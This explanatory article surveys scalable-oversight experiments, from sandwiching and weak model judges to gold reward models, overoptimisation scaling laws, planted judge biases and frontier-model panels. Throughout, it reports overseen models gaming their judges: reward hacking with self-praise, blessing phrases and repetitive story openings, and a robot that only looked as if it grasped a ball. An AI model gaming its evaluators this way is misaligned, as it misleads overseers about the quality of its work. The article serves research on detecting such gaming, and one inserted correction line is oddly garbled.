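# Stronger AI models as the expert reference in oversight experiments

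## What is the expert tier, and why would a model fill it?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems that are better at a task than whoever checks their work. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, largely on human judgments. People write sample answers or pick the better of two, and training pushes the model towards what they approve of. This works as long as those people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh points out that supervised learning relies heavily on labelers who are more capable than the model, which becomes a bigger problem as models improve. A model that is more capable than its labelers can learn to give answers that only look right, and the labelers may have no way of noticing.

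The remedies researchers have proposed are hard to test. Suppose a team invents a procedure that should let a layperson supervise a medical chatbot. To test it, someone has to know which of the layperson's verdicts were correct, and the layperson doesn't. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, attributes this difficulty to the definition of the field, since the tasks that call for scalable oversight are the ones people struggle to evaluate, which makes it hard to verify that a method has succeeded on them.

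An oversight experiment has an overseer, the person or model whose judgments are being tested, and an overseen model, the more capable system whose answers the overseer judges. It also needs a third party, the expert tier, to supply correct verdicts that the overseer cannot see. Researchers score the overseer against these verdicts.

### Sandwiching

The usual design goes back to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which Ajeya Cotra wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her starting example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had learned from a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies and could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, however, it continued a prompt the way a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understand less about medicine than the model could get its best advice,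 and how they could tell that they had.

Cotra suggested practising on tasks where the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, and looking for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. She called this sandwiching. In one of her examples, researchers first train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both languages. They then try to match that performance with feedback only from people who are fluent in one language and have at most a dictionary for the other. The bilingual group shows what good supervision would have achieved.

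Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a protocol and ran a first, simplified version. The protocol has three roles. The non-expert participants understand the task and try to do it honestly, but they lack some skill or knowledge it requires. The model has most of that skill but does not reliably use it. The experts have the skill and also make a good-faith effort, but they stay out of the experiment until the end of each cycle. The non-experts may not ask them anything or read anything they have written. This exclusion matters because it puts the non-experts in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system that outperforms the best human specialists, except that in the experiment someone can later tell them where they went wrong.

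One of the two tasks in that study used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story properly takes 15 to 30 minutes. Participants had five, but they could chat with a language model that had the whole story in its input. Participants alone averaged 48.6% correct, and the model alone scored 59.2%. Participants who could question the model averaged 76.8%, and combining their answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised the score to 86.0%. The results list 93.5% for expert humans.

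The sample was small, with four participants and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant, who got 89% without any help, from the results because someone who does not need the model is not a non-expert in the relevant sense. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which the full protocol forbids.

No expert took part, either. The 93.5% is a published estimate from earlier work on readers without a time limit. The other task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Its expert figure of 90.0% is only the benchmark creators' assumption about what a committee of experts would score.

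Even so, the experiment depends on the expert tier for both its answer key and its ceiling. Researchers use the key to score participants and to determine who was right when a participant overrules the model. They use the expert score as the ceiling for measuring improvement. Help from the model took the average participant from 48.6% to 76.8%, about 63% of the way to the expert score. If the true ceiling were five points lower, the same gain would cover about 71% of the distance. Researchers often report this share as the "performance gap recovered", so an error in the ceiling changes the main result.

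Bowman and colleagues call their shortcut "labels in place of experts". If a task has a reliable test set, researchers can score the overseer against it instead of using live experts. Bowman and colleagues concede that without experts it is harder to measure the best performance that expert supervision could have drawn from the model. Most later experiments have taken the same shortcut. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) say they replace the expert group with fixed labels across nine question-answering tasks. Many of these labels still rely on human expertise, but people supplied it years before the experiment began.

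### Replacing the non-expert

When a dataset fills the expert tier, the only people left in a sandwiching experiment are the non-experts, who are slow and expensive. So researchers often replace them with a weak language model, which is called artificial sandwiching. Kenton and colleagues did this to cut costs and iterate faster, and their study ran to about 5 million model calls. By comparison, the human part of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) even defines scalable oversight without mentioning people, as research on protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

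An experiment can replace the non-expert with a model without changing the expert tier, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does. A small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges a stronger model's answers to mathematics problems during training. The stronger model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the researchers can see this happening because they can verify the final answers.

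A weak model may still be a poor substitute for a person because, for example, it may defer to the stronger system. There is also direct evidence, from October 2026, that people and models respond differently to the same oversight protocol. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each pair containing one true and one false statement, covering ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

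The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). The study balanced people who held a correct general belief about the topic with people who held a false one, so a starting accuracy near 50% is unsurprising. Human accuracy did not improve under consultancy, a protocol in which a single model argues for one assigned answer.

Debate affected the model judges very differently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed without an assigned belief, but when the researchers first instructed it to adopt one, which was false half of the time, debate raised it from 50.3% to 60.1%. "Weaker AI models do not" is therefore a bit strong as a title, and the abstract's word, "mixed", is more accurate.

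The comparison has three limitations. The commercial models started at around 85% or higher without any assigned belief, so debate had little to correct, and they still finished far above the humans. Some of these models are also not much weaker than the debater. Finally, the researchers wrote the statements and no domain experts checked them, so the researchers are in effect the study's expert tier.

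Khan and colleagues got a different result two years earlier. When they hid the QuALITY story from the judges, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' from 48% to 76%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and helps less when the judge has to give up a belief. That seems plausible given the older data too. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering on tasks where the judge could not see the source text, and had mixed results elsewhere.

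[Correction to the sentence above: "That seems plausible to me-free readers of the older data too" should read "The older data fit that explanation".]

The people and the models in the 2026 study were scored against the same answer key, so the difference in their results comes from the overseers. A protocol that works with a model as the judge may not work with a person, and vice versa.

### Replacing the expert

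Using a strong model as the expert is a separate decision from using a weak model as the layperson, and it carries a different risk. If the strong model is a poor substitute for the expert, the accuracy measurement itself is inaccurate, whereas a poor substitute for the layperson only means that the experiment measures the accuracy of the wrong kind of judge. A model in the expert tier is called a reference model, and it can do the expert's work in several ways.

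- It can label individual items, which researchers then compare with the overseer's labels. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had three leading models from different developers decide whether answers met each criterion of a marking scheme, and checked cheaper judges against the majority vote.
- It can score whole outputs, as gold reward models do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated graders, describes a "gold judge" that scored models trained against other judges, and whose verdicts those models' outputs also managed to corrupt.
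- It can write the reference answers. A strong model might work out a chemistry problem in full, for example, and a grader would then mark the overseer's chosen answer against that solution.
- It can be the same model as the overseer, with more information or more computation. The "expert judge" of Khan and colleagues is a judge model that gets to read the full story, and it scored 92.5%, against 75.6% for judges who saw only the debate.

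In that last example, the model fills only part of the expert tier, because it sets the ceiling but the answer key still comes from the QuALITY dataset. Extra computation can create a similar gap in performance. When Bowman and colleagues sampled 20 lines of reasoning from their model and kept the one that a second model rated best, their model's QuALITY score rose from 59.2% to 66.9%, though they did not use the improved version as a reference.

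Cost and speed are the obvious reasons for using a reference model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models against cheap judges and found 53,447 cases in which the judge newly credited a criterion that all three reference models rejected. An expert who spent one minute on each would need about 890 hours, not counting the verdicts on which nobody disagreed. The researchers call their three reference-model calls per criterion expensive, but a team can repeat them at every stage of training.

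Many tasks also have no answer key. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, but a reply to a worried patient has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, and two very different replies may both be good. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each question. A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller pieces, but someone still has to decide whether a reply meets each criterion.

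Another reason to use a model is that experts are scarce. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the field's central difficulty as getting a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system. Khan and colleagues go further and expect that models will surpass expert knowledge and that no trusted labels will then exist. This is probably the most serious reason for using a reference model, but also the least comfortable, because experts can't check the reference on a task that none of them can do.

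The designs differ in who holds which role:

| Design | Overseer | Expert tier |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching as Cotra proposed it | Non-expert people | Human experts |
| First run by Bowman and colleagues | Non-expert people | Existing answer key |
| Artificial sandwiching, as in Kenton and colleagues | Weaker model | Existing answer key |
| Reference model, as in Mahmoud and colleagues | Cheaper model | Panel of stronger models |

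In the last row, models fill both roles. When the cheap judge and the panel disagree there, either could be wrong, and the disagreement alone does not show which.

### Agreement and ground truth

Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone in the experiment has it. A reference model's verdict is an estimate of it. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth, and explain that "incorrect" in their results is shorthand for a criterion that the panel unanimously rejected.

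Such an experiment directly measures the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in that study, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. The agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge is more lenient or stricter than the panel. Another candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed on 61.9% of criteria. It was more lenient on 37.1%, giving credit that the panel refused, and stricter on only 1.0%.

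The agreement rate also flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the agreement rate expected if each judge gave verdicts at random in its usual proportions of "accept" and "reject". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

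Suppose the reference model accepts 90 of 100 answers, and an overseer accepts all 100 without reading them. They agree on 90 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Chance agreement is also 0.90, because the overseer always accepts and the reference accepts 90% of the time, so kappa is 0.

A second overseer reads the answers and also accepts 90 and rejects 10. It agrees with the reference on 85 acceptances and 5 rejections, so its agreement rate is again 90%. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa therefore distinguishes the two overseers even though their agreement rates are the same.

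Kappa does not correct for errors in the reference. If the reference model wrongly accepts an answer, an overseer scores higher on both measures by accepting it too than by correctly rejecting it.

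## What can be learned when the stronger model's label is true by definition?

If the experimenter defines the verdicts of the stronger model, called the gold model, as the truth, that model cannot be wrong. In this artificial setting, the better of two answers is whichever one the gold model scores higher. Weaker judges, called proxy judges, learn to imitate the gold model. An AI system then trains to score well with the proxy judges, and the gold model's score shows how much the system has really improved.

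If a proxy judge and the gold model disagree within the experiment, the proxy is wrong by definition, and no expert is needed. But the results then apply only to quality as the gold model judges it. To draw conclusions about which answers people would find good, a researcher has to treat the gold model as an approximation of people, and then its errors matter again.

### Gao's gold model

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared, so its scores predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, too much of this training makes the answers worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law,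 the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure the effect. Human judges would have been too expensive, because the differences are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. So they put a model in the judges' place:

1. The gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, where it had learned from human comparisons.
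2. The overseen model, a version of GPT-3, wrote two answers to the same prompt. The gold model scored both, and the higher score always won. This produced 100,000 artificial comparisons.
3. Proxy judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of the comparisons. The other 10,000 served to test them.
4. The researchers optimised the overseen model against a single proxy judge.
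5. The gold model scored the resulting answers, and the overseen model never received those scores.

They used two methods for step 4. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the overseen model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

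To put both methods on a scale, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero while the optimised system gives answers with the same probabilities as the original, and it grows as the two drift apart. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9. They then fitted one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

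$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gold score, set to zero for the original model, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The subscripts stand for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how much optimisation raises the gold score, and $\beta$ measures how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on properties of the proxy judge, such as its size. The RL formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

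The best place to stop is at the peak of the curve. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and its distance. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

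Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula still fit, which is good evidence that it describes more than the data it was chosen from. They also found that $\beta$ shrinks smoothly as the proxy judge grows, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changes. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, whatever their size.

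They linked the two coefficients to two kinds of Goodhart effect. In the first, which they associate with $\alpha$, the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for favourable noise. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, only half of the apparent improvement is real. Simple noise like this slows the rise of the gold score but cannot make it fall. They associate the second kind with $\beta$ and consider it the main cause of the fall. It occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy might reward length far past the point where it helps.

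They also used the formula to predict the effect of collecting fresh labels during training. If the gold model labels new answers and a new proxy learns from them in each of $k$ rounds, the final gold score should rise by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round.

### Checking a simulation against people

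Gao and colleagues did not repeat their runs with human labels, but Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared training on model labels with training on human labels in *AlpacaFarm*. AlpacaFarm simulates human feedback by having language models, accessed through OpenAI's API, choose between two answers. It was meant to find out cheaply which training methods work, so that developers could then use the best ones with real human feedback.

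The simulator relies on what Dubois and colleagues call an "oracle LLM" (large language model), a model much more powerful than the ones under study, whose choices can stand in for people's. Such a model was easy to find in 2023, when GPT-4 and related models judged models built on LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that this approach fails for anyone building a state-of-the-art model, since no stronger model exists to judge it.

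They ran the main training methods twice, once with simulated labels for training and simulated judges for the final evaluation, and once with crowdworkers for both. Across all the systems they compared, including some they had not trained themselves, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. Without the systems from elsewhere, only six entries remained and the correlation was 0.94, which is what a single swap between neighbours would produce.

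The scores are win rates against an older OpenAI model, and each has an uncertainty of about 1.7 percentage points. Subtracting the score of the starting model, which had learned from 10,000 example answers, gives the gain from each method:

| Method | Gain in simulation (points) | Gain with people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard RL algorithm | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | +8.3 | +6.4 |
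| Expert iteration, which retrains on best-of-n answers | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Imitating 52,000 example answers | +2.5 | −3.6 |
| Imitating the preferred answer of each pair | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The methods rank in the same order in the simulation and the human results, except that the starting model and the model that imitated more examples swap places. The sizes of the benefits match well for PPO but badly for methods further down. Expert iteration gives half the benefit of PPO in the simulation but only about an eighth in the human results.

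The models transferred much less well than the ranking. PPO was the best method in the simulator, but the model it trained on simulated labels won 43% of comparisons judged by people, about the same as the starting model's 44%. With human labels, PPO reached 55%. Some settings did not transfer either. For example, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and the useful range for that penalty differed between simulated and human feedback.

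The most instructive failure came from a single GPT-4 prompt that agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% against 66%). Models trained and evaluated with this judge showed no overoptimisation, while models trained and evaluated with human judgements did. A developer relying on the GPT-4 judge would therefore have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. Dubois and colleagues suspected that the judge was too consistent, so their standard simulator uses 13 simulated judges and reverses 25% of the training labels at random. With this simulator, win rates rise and then fall, as they do with human judges.

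Overoptimisation doesn't always require noisy labels, since it also occurred with Gao's gold model, which labelled without noise. Noise may have mattered here because the reward models were good enough, or the optimisation short enough, that a perfectly consistent judge left little to exploit. Either way, agreement with people on individual answers poorly predicted whether the simulation would reproduce what happens in training.

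### Gold models in 2026

The models in both of those papers are now small and old. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) continues this line of research. Generative reward models are language models that write out a verdict instead of returning a number. The task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. It learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, each pair written to the same prompt, with the higher-voted story counting as the better one. On 1,000 other pairs, its choices matched the votes 79% of the time. It then labelled more stories, and proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from those labels. The proxies then trained story-writing models by choosing the better story in each newly written pair.

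The study compared two kinds of proxy. "Answer-Only" judges write only the verdict, and "Thinking" judges write out some reasoning first. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writer trained by the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. The intervals exclude zero in five of the eight cases. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful.

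Even among judges of the same kind, a more accurate judge could train a worse writer. A Thinking judge saved partway through its training, when it agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs, trained a better writer than the same judge at 82.3%. Gao's curve also reappeared. In one run, the proxy's rating of the story-writer rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions can be compared.

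Raychev and colleagues call their gold model a learned anchor and state that it is not an independently established measure of human writing quality. The model agrees fairly well with Reddit votes on stories that people wrote. No people judged the stories that models wrote after heavy optimisation, so this agreement doesn't show that the gold model's preferences are reliable on those stories.

A second model, a much larger Qwen3, compared the best outputs from the two kinds of training in two of the eight settings. It preferred the Answer-Only output in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. The gold model's ratings imply Answer-Only win rates of about 69% and 82% in those settings, while the second judge's were 43% and 63%. These results do little to confirm the gold model's ratings, though those ratings have wide margins of error and the second judge could be the worse of the two.

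In the setting with the 43% result, 94% of the Answer-Only writer's best-rated stories began with the same line. A person reading several of them would notice this at once. The gold model compares two stories at a time and has no information about the others, so the repetition does not lower their ratings.

### Planting the flaw

In all these studies, the proxy judge's flaws are accidental by-products of imperfect learning. An experimenter who instead adds a flaw on purpose can know exactly what the overseen model is exploiting.

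One such experiment uses a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. The overseen model, Llama 2 7B, learns to give one-word clues that help a teammate pick the six good words on the table and avoid the four bad ones. The teammate is a fixed program that guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad word. The true score is the number of good words it has guessed.

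The overseer is also a program. The flawless version, which serves as the reference, compares the clue with every word and computes the exact score. It can't be wrong, because the game defines the correct score. The flawed versions fail in ways that resemble human carelessness: a lazy overseer doesn't check all the good words, a negligent one skips some of the bad words, and a biased one misjudges how similar two words are.

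The overseen model might of course never stumble on the flaw. To find out how much damage the flaw could do, the experimenters paid the model for exploiting it:

$$R = R_o + \alpha\,(R_o - R_r)$$

$R$ is the reward used in training, $R_o$ is the score from the overseer under test, and $R_r$ is the score from the reference overseer. The coefficient $\alpha$, which is unrelated to Gao's, sets how much extra reward the model gets for each point by which the tested overseer overrates a clue. With $\alpha = 0$, the model is trained only to satisfy the tested overseer.

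Suppose the overseer scores an honest clue and a misleading clue at 4 each, while the reference scores them at 4 and 2. Ordinary training would reward both clues equally. Now add a bonus of $\alpha$ times the difference between the overseer's score and the reference's. With $\alpha = 0.375$, the honest clue still earns 4, but the misleading one earns 4 + 0.375 × 2 = 4.75. The bonus is zero when the overseer and the reference agree, so a model cannot earn it by giving clues that both score badly.

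In the simplest protocol, with an overseer that ignored one of the four bad words, setting $\alpha$ to 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words. The overseer's score fell by only about 0.05, so someone watching it would barely have noticed a change. A protocol that made the model list the words it was aiming at was harder to exploit. Even with a worse flaw and an $\alpha$ of 0.75, the true score fell by only about 0.3. An oversight method that holds up under this kind of pressure deserves more trust than one that has only worked in an ordinary run.

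In the experiment, listing the target words also made up for laziness, and critiques from a second model made up for negligence, but both results follow from how the programs were written. Neither protocol helps against bias, because the overseer still has to make the final comparison itself.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant flaws in a language-model judge. Their environment, CHERRL, is aimed at training with marking schemes, the setting in which Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer their judges' flaws from disagreement with a panel of frontier models. In CHERRL one judge scores an answer normally, a second judge looks for one particular feature, and the training reward adds the two:

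$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\,b_{\text{target}}$$

$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the normal judge's score. The bonus $b_{\text{target}}$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the planted bias, 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were certain words, a fixed layout, blessing phrases, and sentences praising the answer that contains them. Each was tested on both instruction-following tasks and health questions.

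The overseen model, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. On the health questions, it began adding blessing phrases around step 68 and self-praise only around step 460. It found planted features sooner if they correlated with good answers early in training. Self-praise correlated with worse answers at first, so ordinary training initially discouraged it. The order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bias.

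CHERRL is less exact than CodeNames. Researchers know precisely how much of the reward comes from the bonus, but the "unbiased" score comes from another language model, which has its own flaws. Wang and colleagues call this score an "operational reference" for quality, and "unbiased" means only that it excludes the bonus. They also had to choose thresholds for when exploitation begins, and for the fixed layout the starting point ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds.

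IFBench, a test of whether models follow checkable instructions, provides some evidence of real damage that doesn't depend on the two judges. The model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus.

### From the artificial world to human judgment

The finding that true quality rises and then falls carries over best to other settings. Gao and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-3 models, and Dubois and colleagues saw it when people supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. Raychev and colleagues found it again with a different kind of judge, task and training method. A developer who sees a reward score climbing should therefore expect true quality to fall eventually, whoever supplied the reward model's training labels.

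Optimisation pushes answers away from what the proxy saw in training, though, and they may be just as unfamiliar to the gold model. When the gold model's score falls, people might agree that the answers have got worse, or the gold model might be misjudging material it never learned to judge. The difference doesn't matter inside the experiment, where the gold model's score is correct by definition, but it does matter for any claim that quality fell.

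The ranking of methods carries over under narrower conditions. AlpacaFarm's ranking held up with people, but the requests were simple and single-turn, and the crowdworkers were chosen partly because they agreed with the researchers. Its methods differed in how they used a judge, and none particularly resembled the simulated judges. In the 2026 study, the competing methods were themselves judges, and the winning kind shared the gold model's answer-only format. Raychev and colleagues say this similarity may explain part of its advantage (all their models also come from one family). In general, I expect a ranking to be least reliable when one of the competing methods resembles the reference.

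How realistic the simulated labels are can also change which remedy looks adequate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Gao's experiment with open models and trained five proxy judges instead of one. With clean labels, averaging the five scores prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. When they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators, averaging no longer prevented it. Using the lowest of the five scores prevented overoptimisation in both cases.

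Effect sizes generalize least well. In the same experiment, using several judges improved results by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, even though the gold model was the same. Gao's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also specific to one gold model and one set of proxies, so nobody can use them to calculate when to stop training on human feedback.

The effect of the overseen model's size is unsettled. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. With Thinking judges, Raychev and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter writer around step 320. Training steps and KL divergence are different measures, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they give a developer opposite impressions of whether larger models need closer watching.

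These experiments leave out failures that come from human judgment itself, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Their setup captures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people who approved of it thought the grasp was real. A gold model's label cannot be mistaken in this way, because the experiment defines it as correct.

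A gold model can still inherit human weaknesses from its training data, but when its labels are true by definition, those weaknesses count as correct judgement. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges, like its crowdworkers, favoured longer answers and lists. If such a judge defines the truth, longer answers are better, and a proxy is right to reward length.

Other human traits may have no counterpart in the gold model. People get tired, run out of time and hold on to their prior beliefs, and in a 2026 debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, people and models responded differently to the same arguments. None of the gold-model studies measures how much damage such traits would do in training. Experimenters could program some of these traits into an overseer, as in CodeNames, but only those already described precisely enough to write down.

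## What have experiments found with frontier models as the reference?

Experimenters can't settle by definition whether training has really improved a chatbot's answers to medical questions. Two studies from 2026 used frontier models, the most capable ones then available, as the expert reference to find out. In both, a cheap judge supplied the training reward. The frontier models graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

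Both studies use rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from a rubric. One criterion might be "advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not. If the judge credits criteria with weights 5 and 2 but not one with weight 3, the answer earns 0.7. The overseen model writes 16 answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

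### Three frontier models against a cheap judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All the judges had the same rubrics and grading instructions, so any difference between their scores comes from the judges.

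Before training began, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority less often on science than on medicine, mostly because it was more lenient:

| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | More lenient | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

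The panel members agreed with each other more than either judge agreed with them. Each panel member matched the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria.

Lenient errors matter most for training. When the judge wrongly gives credit, training teaches the model to produce more of whatever earned it, whereas wrongly refusing credit withholds a reward the model should have received. A judge that is too lenient on one criterion in ten before training can therefore be wrong far more often about what the model produces afterward.

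### The exploitation rate

To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and asked what share of them the whole panel rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N(t)\,J(t)}{\sum w\,N(t)}$$

The sums run over all questions and criteria. $N(t)$ is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint. $J(t)$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion.

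Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel members accept the first, one accepts the second, and none accept the last two. The exploitation rate is (2 + 1) / 10, or 30%. If two rejections were enough, the second criterion would count too and the rate would be 60%.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was credit that no panel member would have given. The exploitation rate for larger overseen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

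The strong judge did much better. Its rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

The model trained with the weak judge still improved. On medical questions, the panel's score for its answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training, then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because a criterion counts only if all three models on the panel reject it. This protects against one unusually strict model. But if all three wrongly reject the same criterion, the rate comes out too high, so the estimate is conservative only if they rarely make that mistake together.

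The researchers also had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge had erred in each case. According to its explanations, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion in 36.0% of cases, credited something the answer never stated in 34.6%, and accepted a related point in place of the required one in 29.4%. The prompt told GPT-5.4 to identify why the judge "was fooled", so its explanations, though believable, are no evidence that the panel was right.

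### How well does the panel match human experts?

Mahmoud and colleagues tested all the judges against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail", which gives the two verdicts equal weight. The F1 score for "pass" combines the share of the judge's passes that the expert also passed with the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passed. The score for "fail" is calculated the same way. A perfect match would score 100.

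| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

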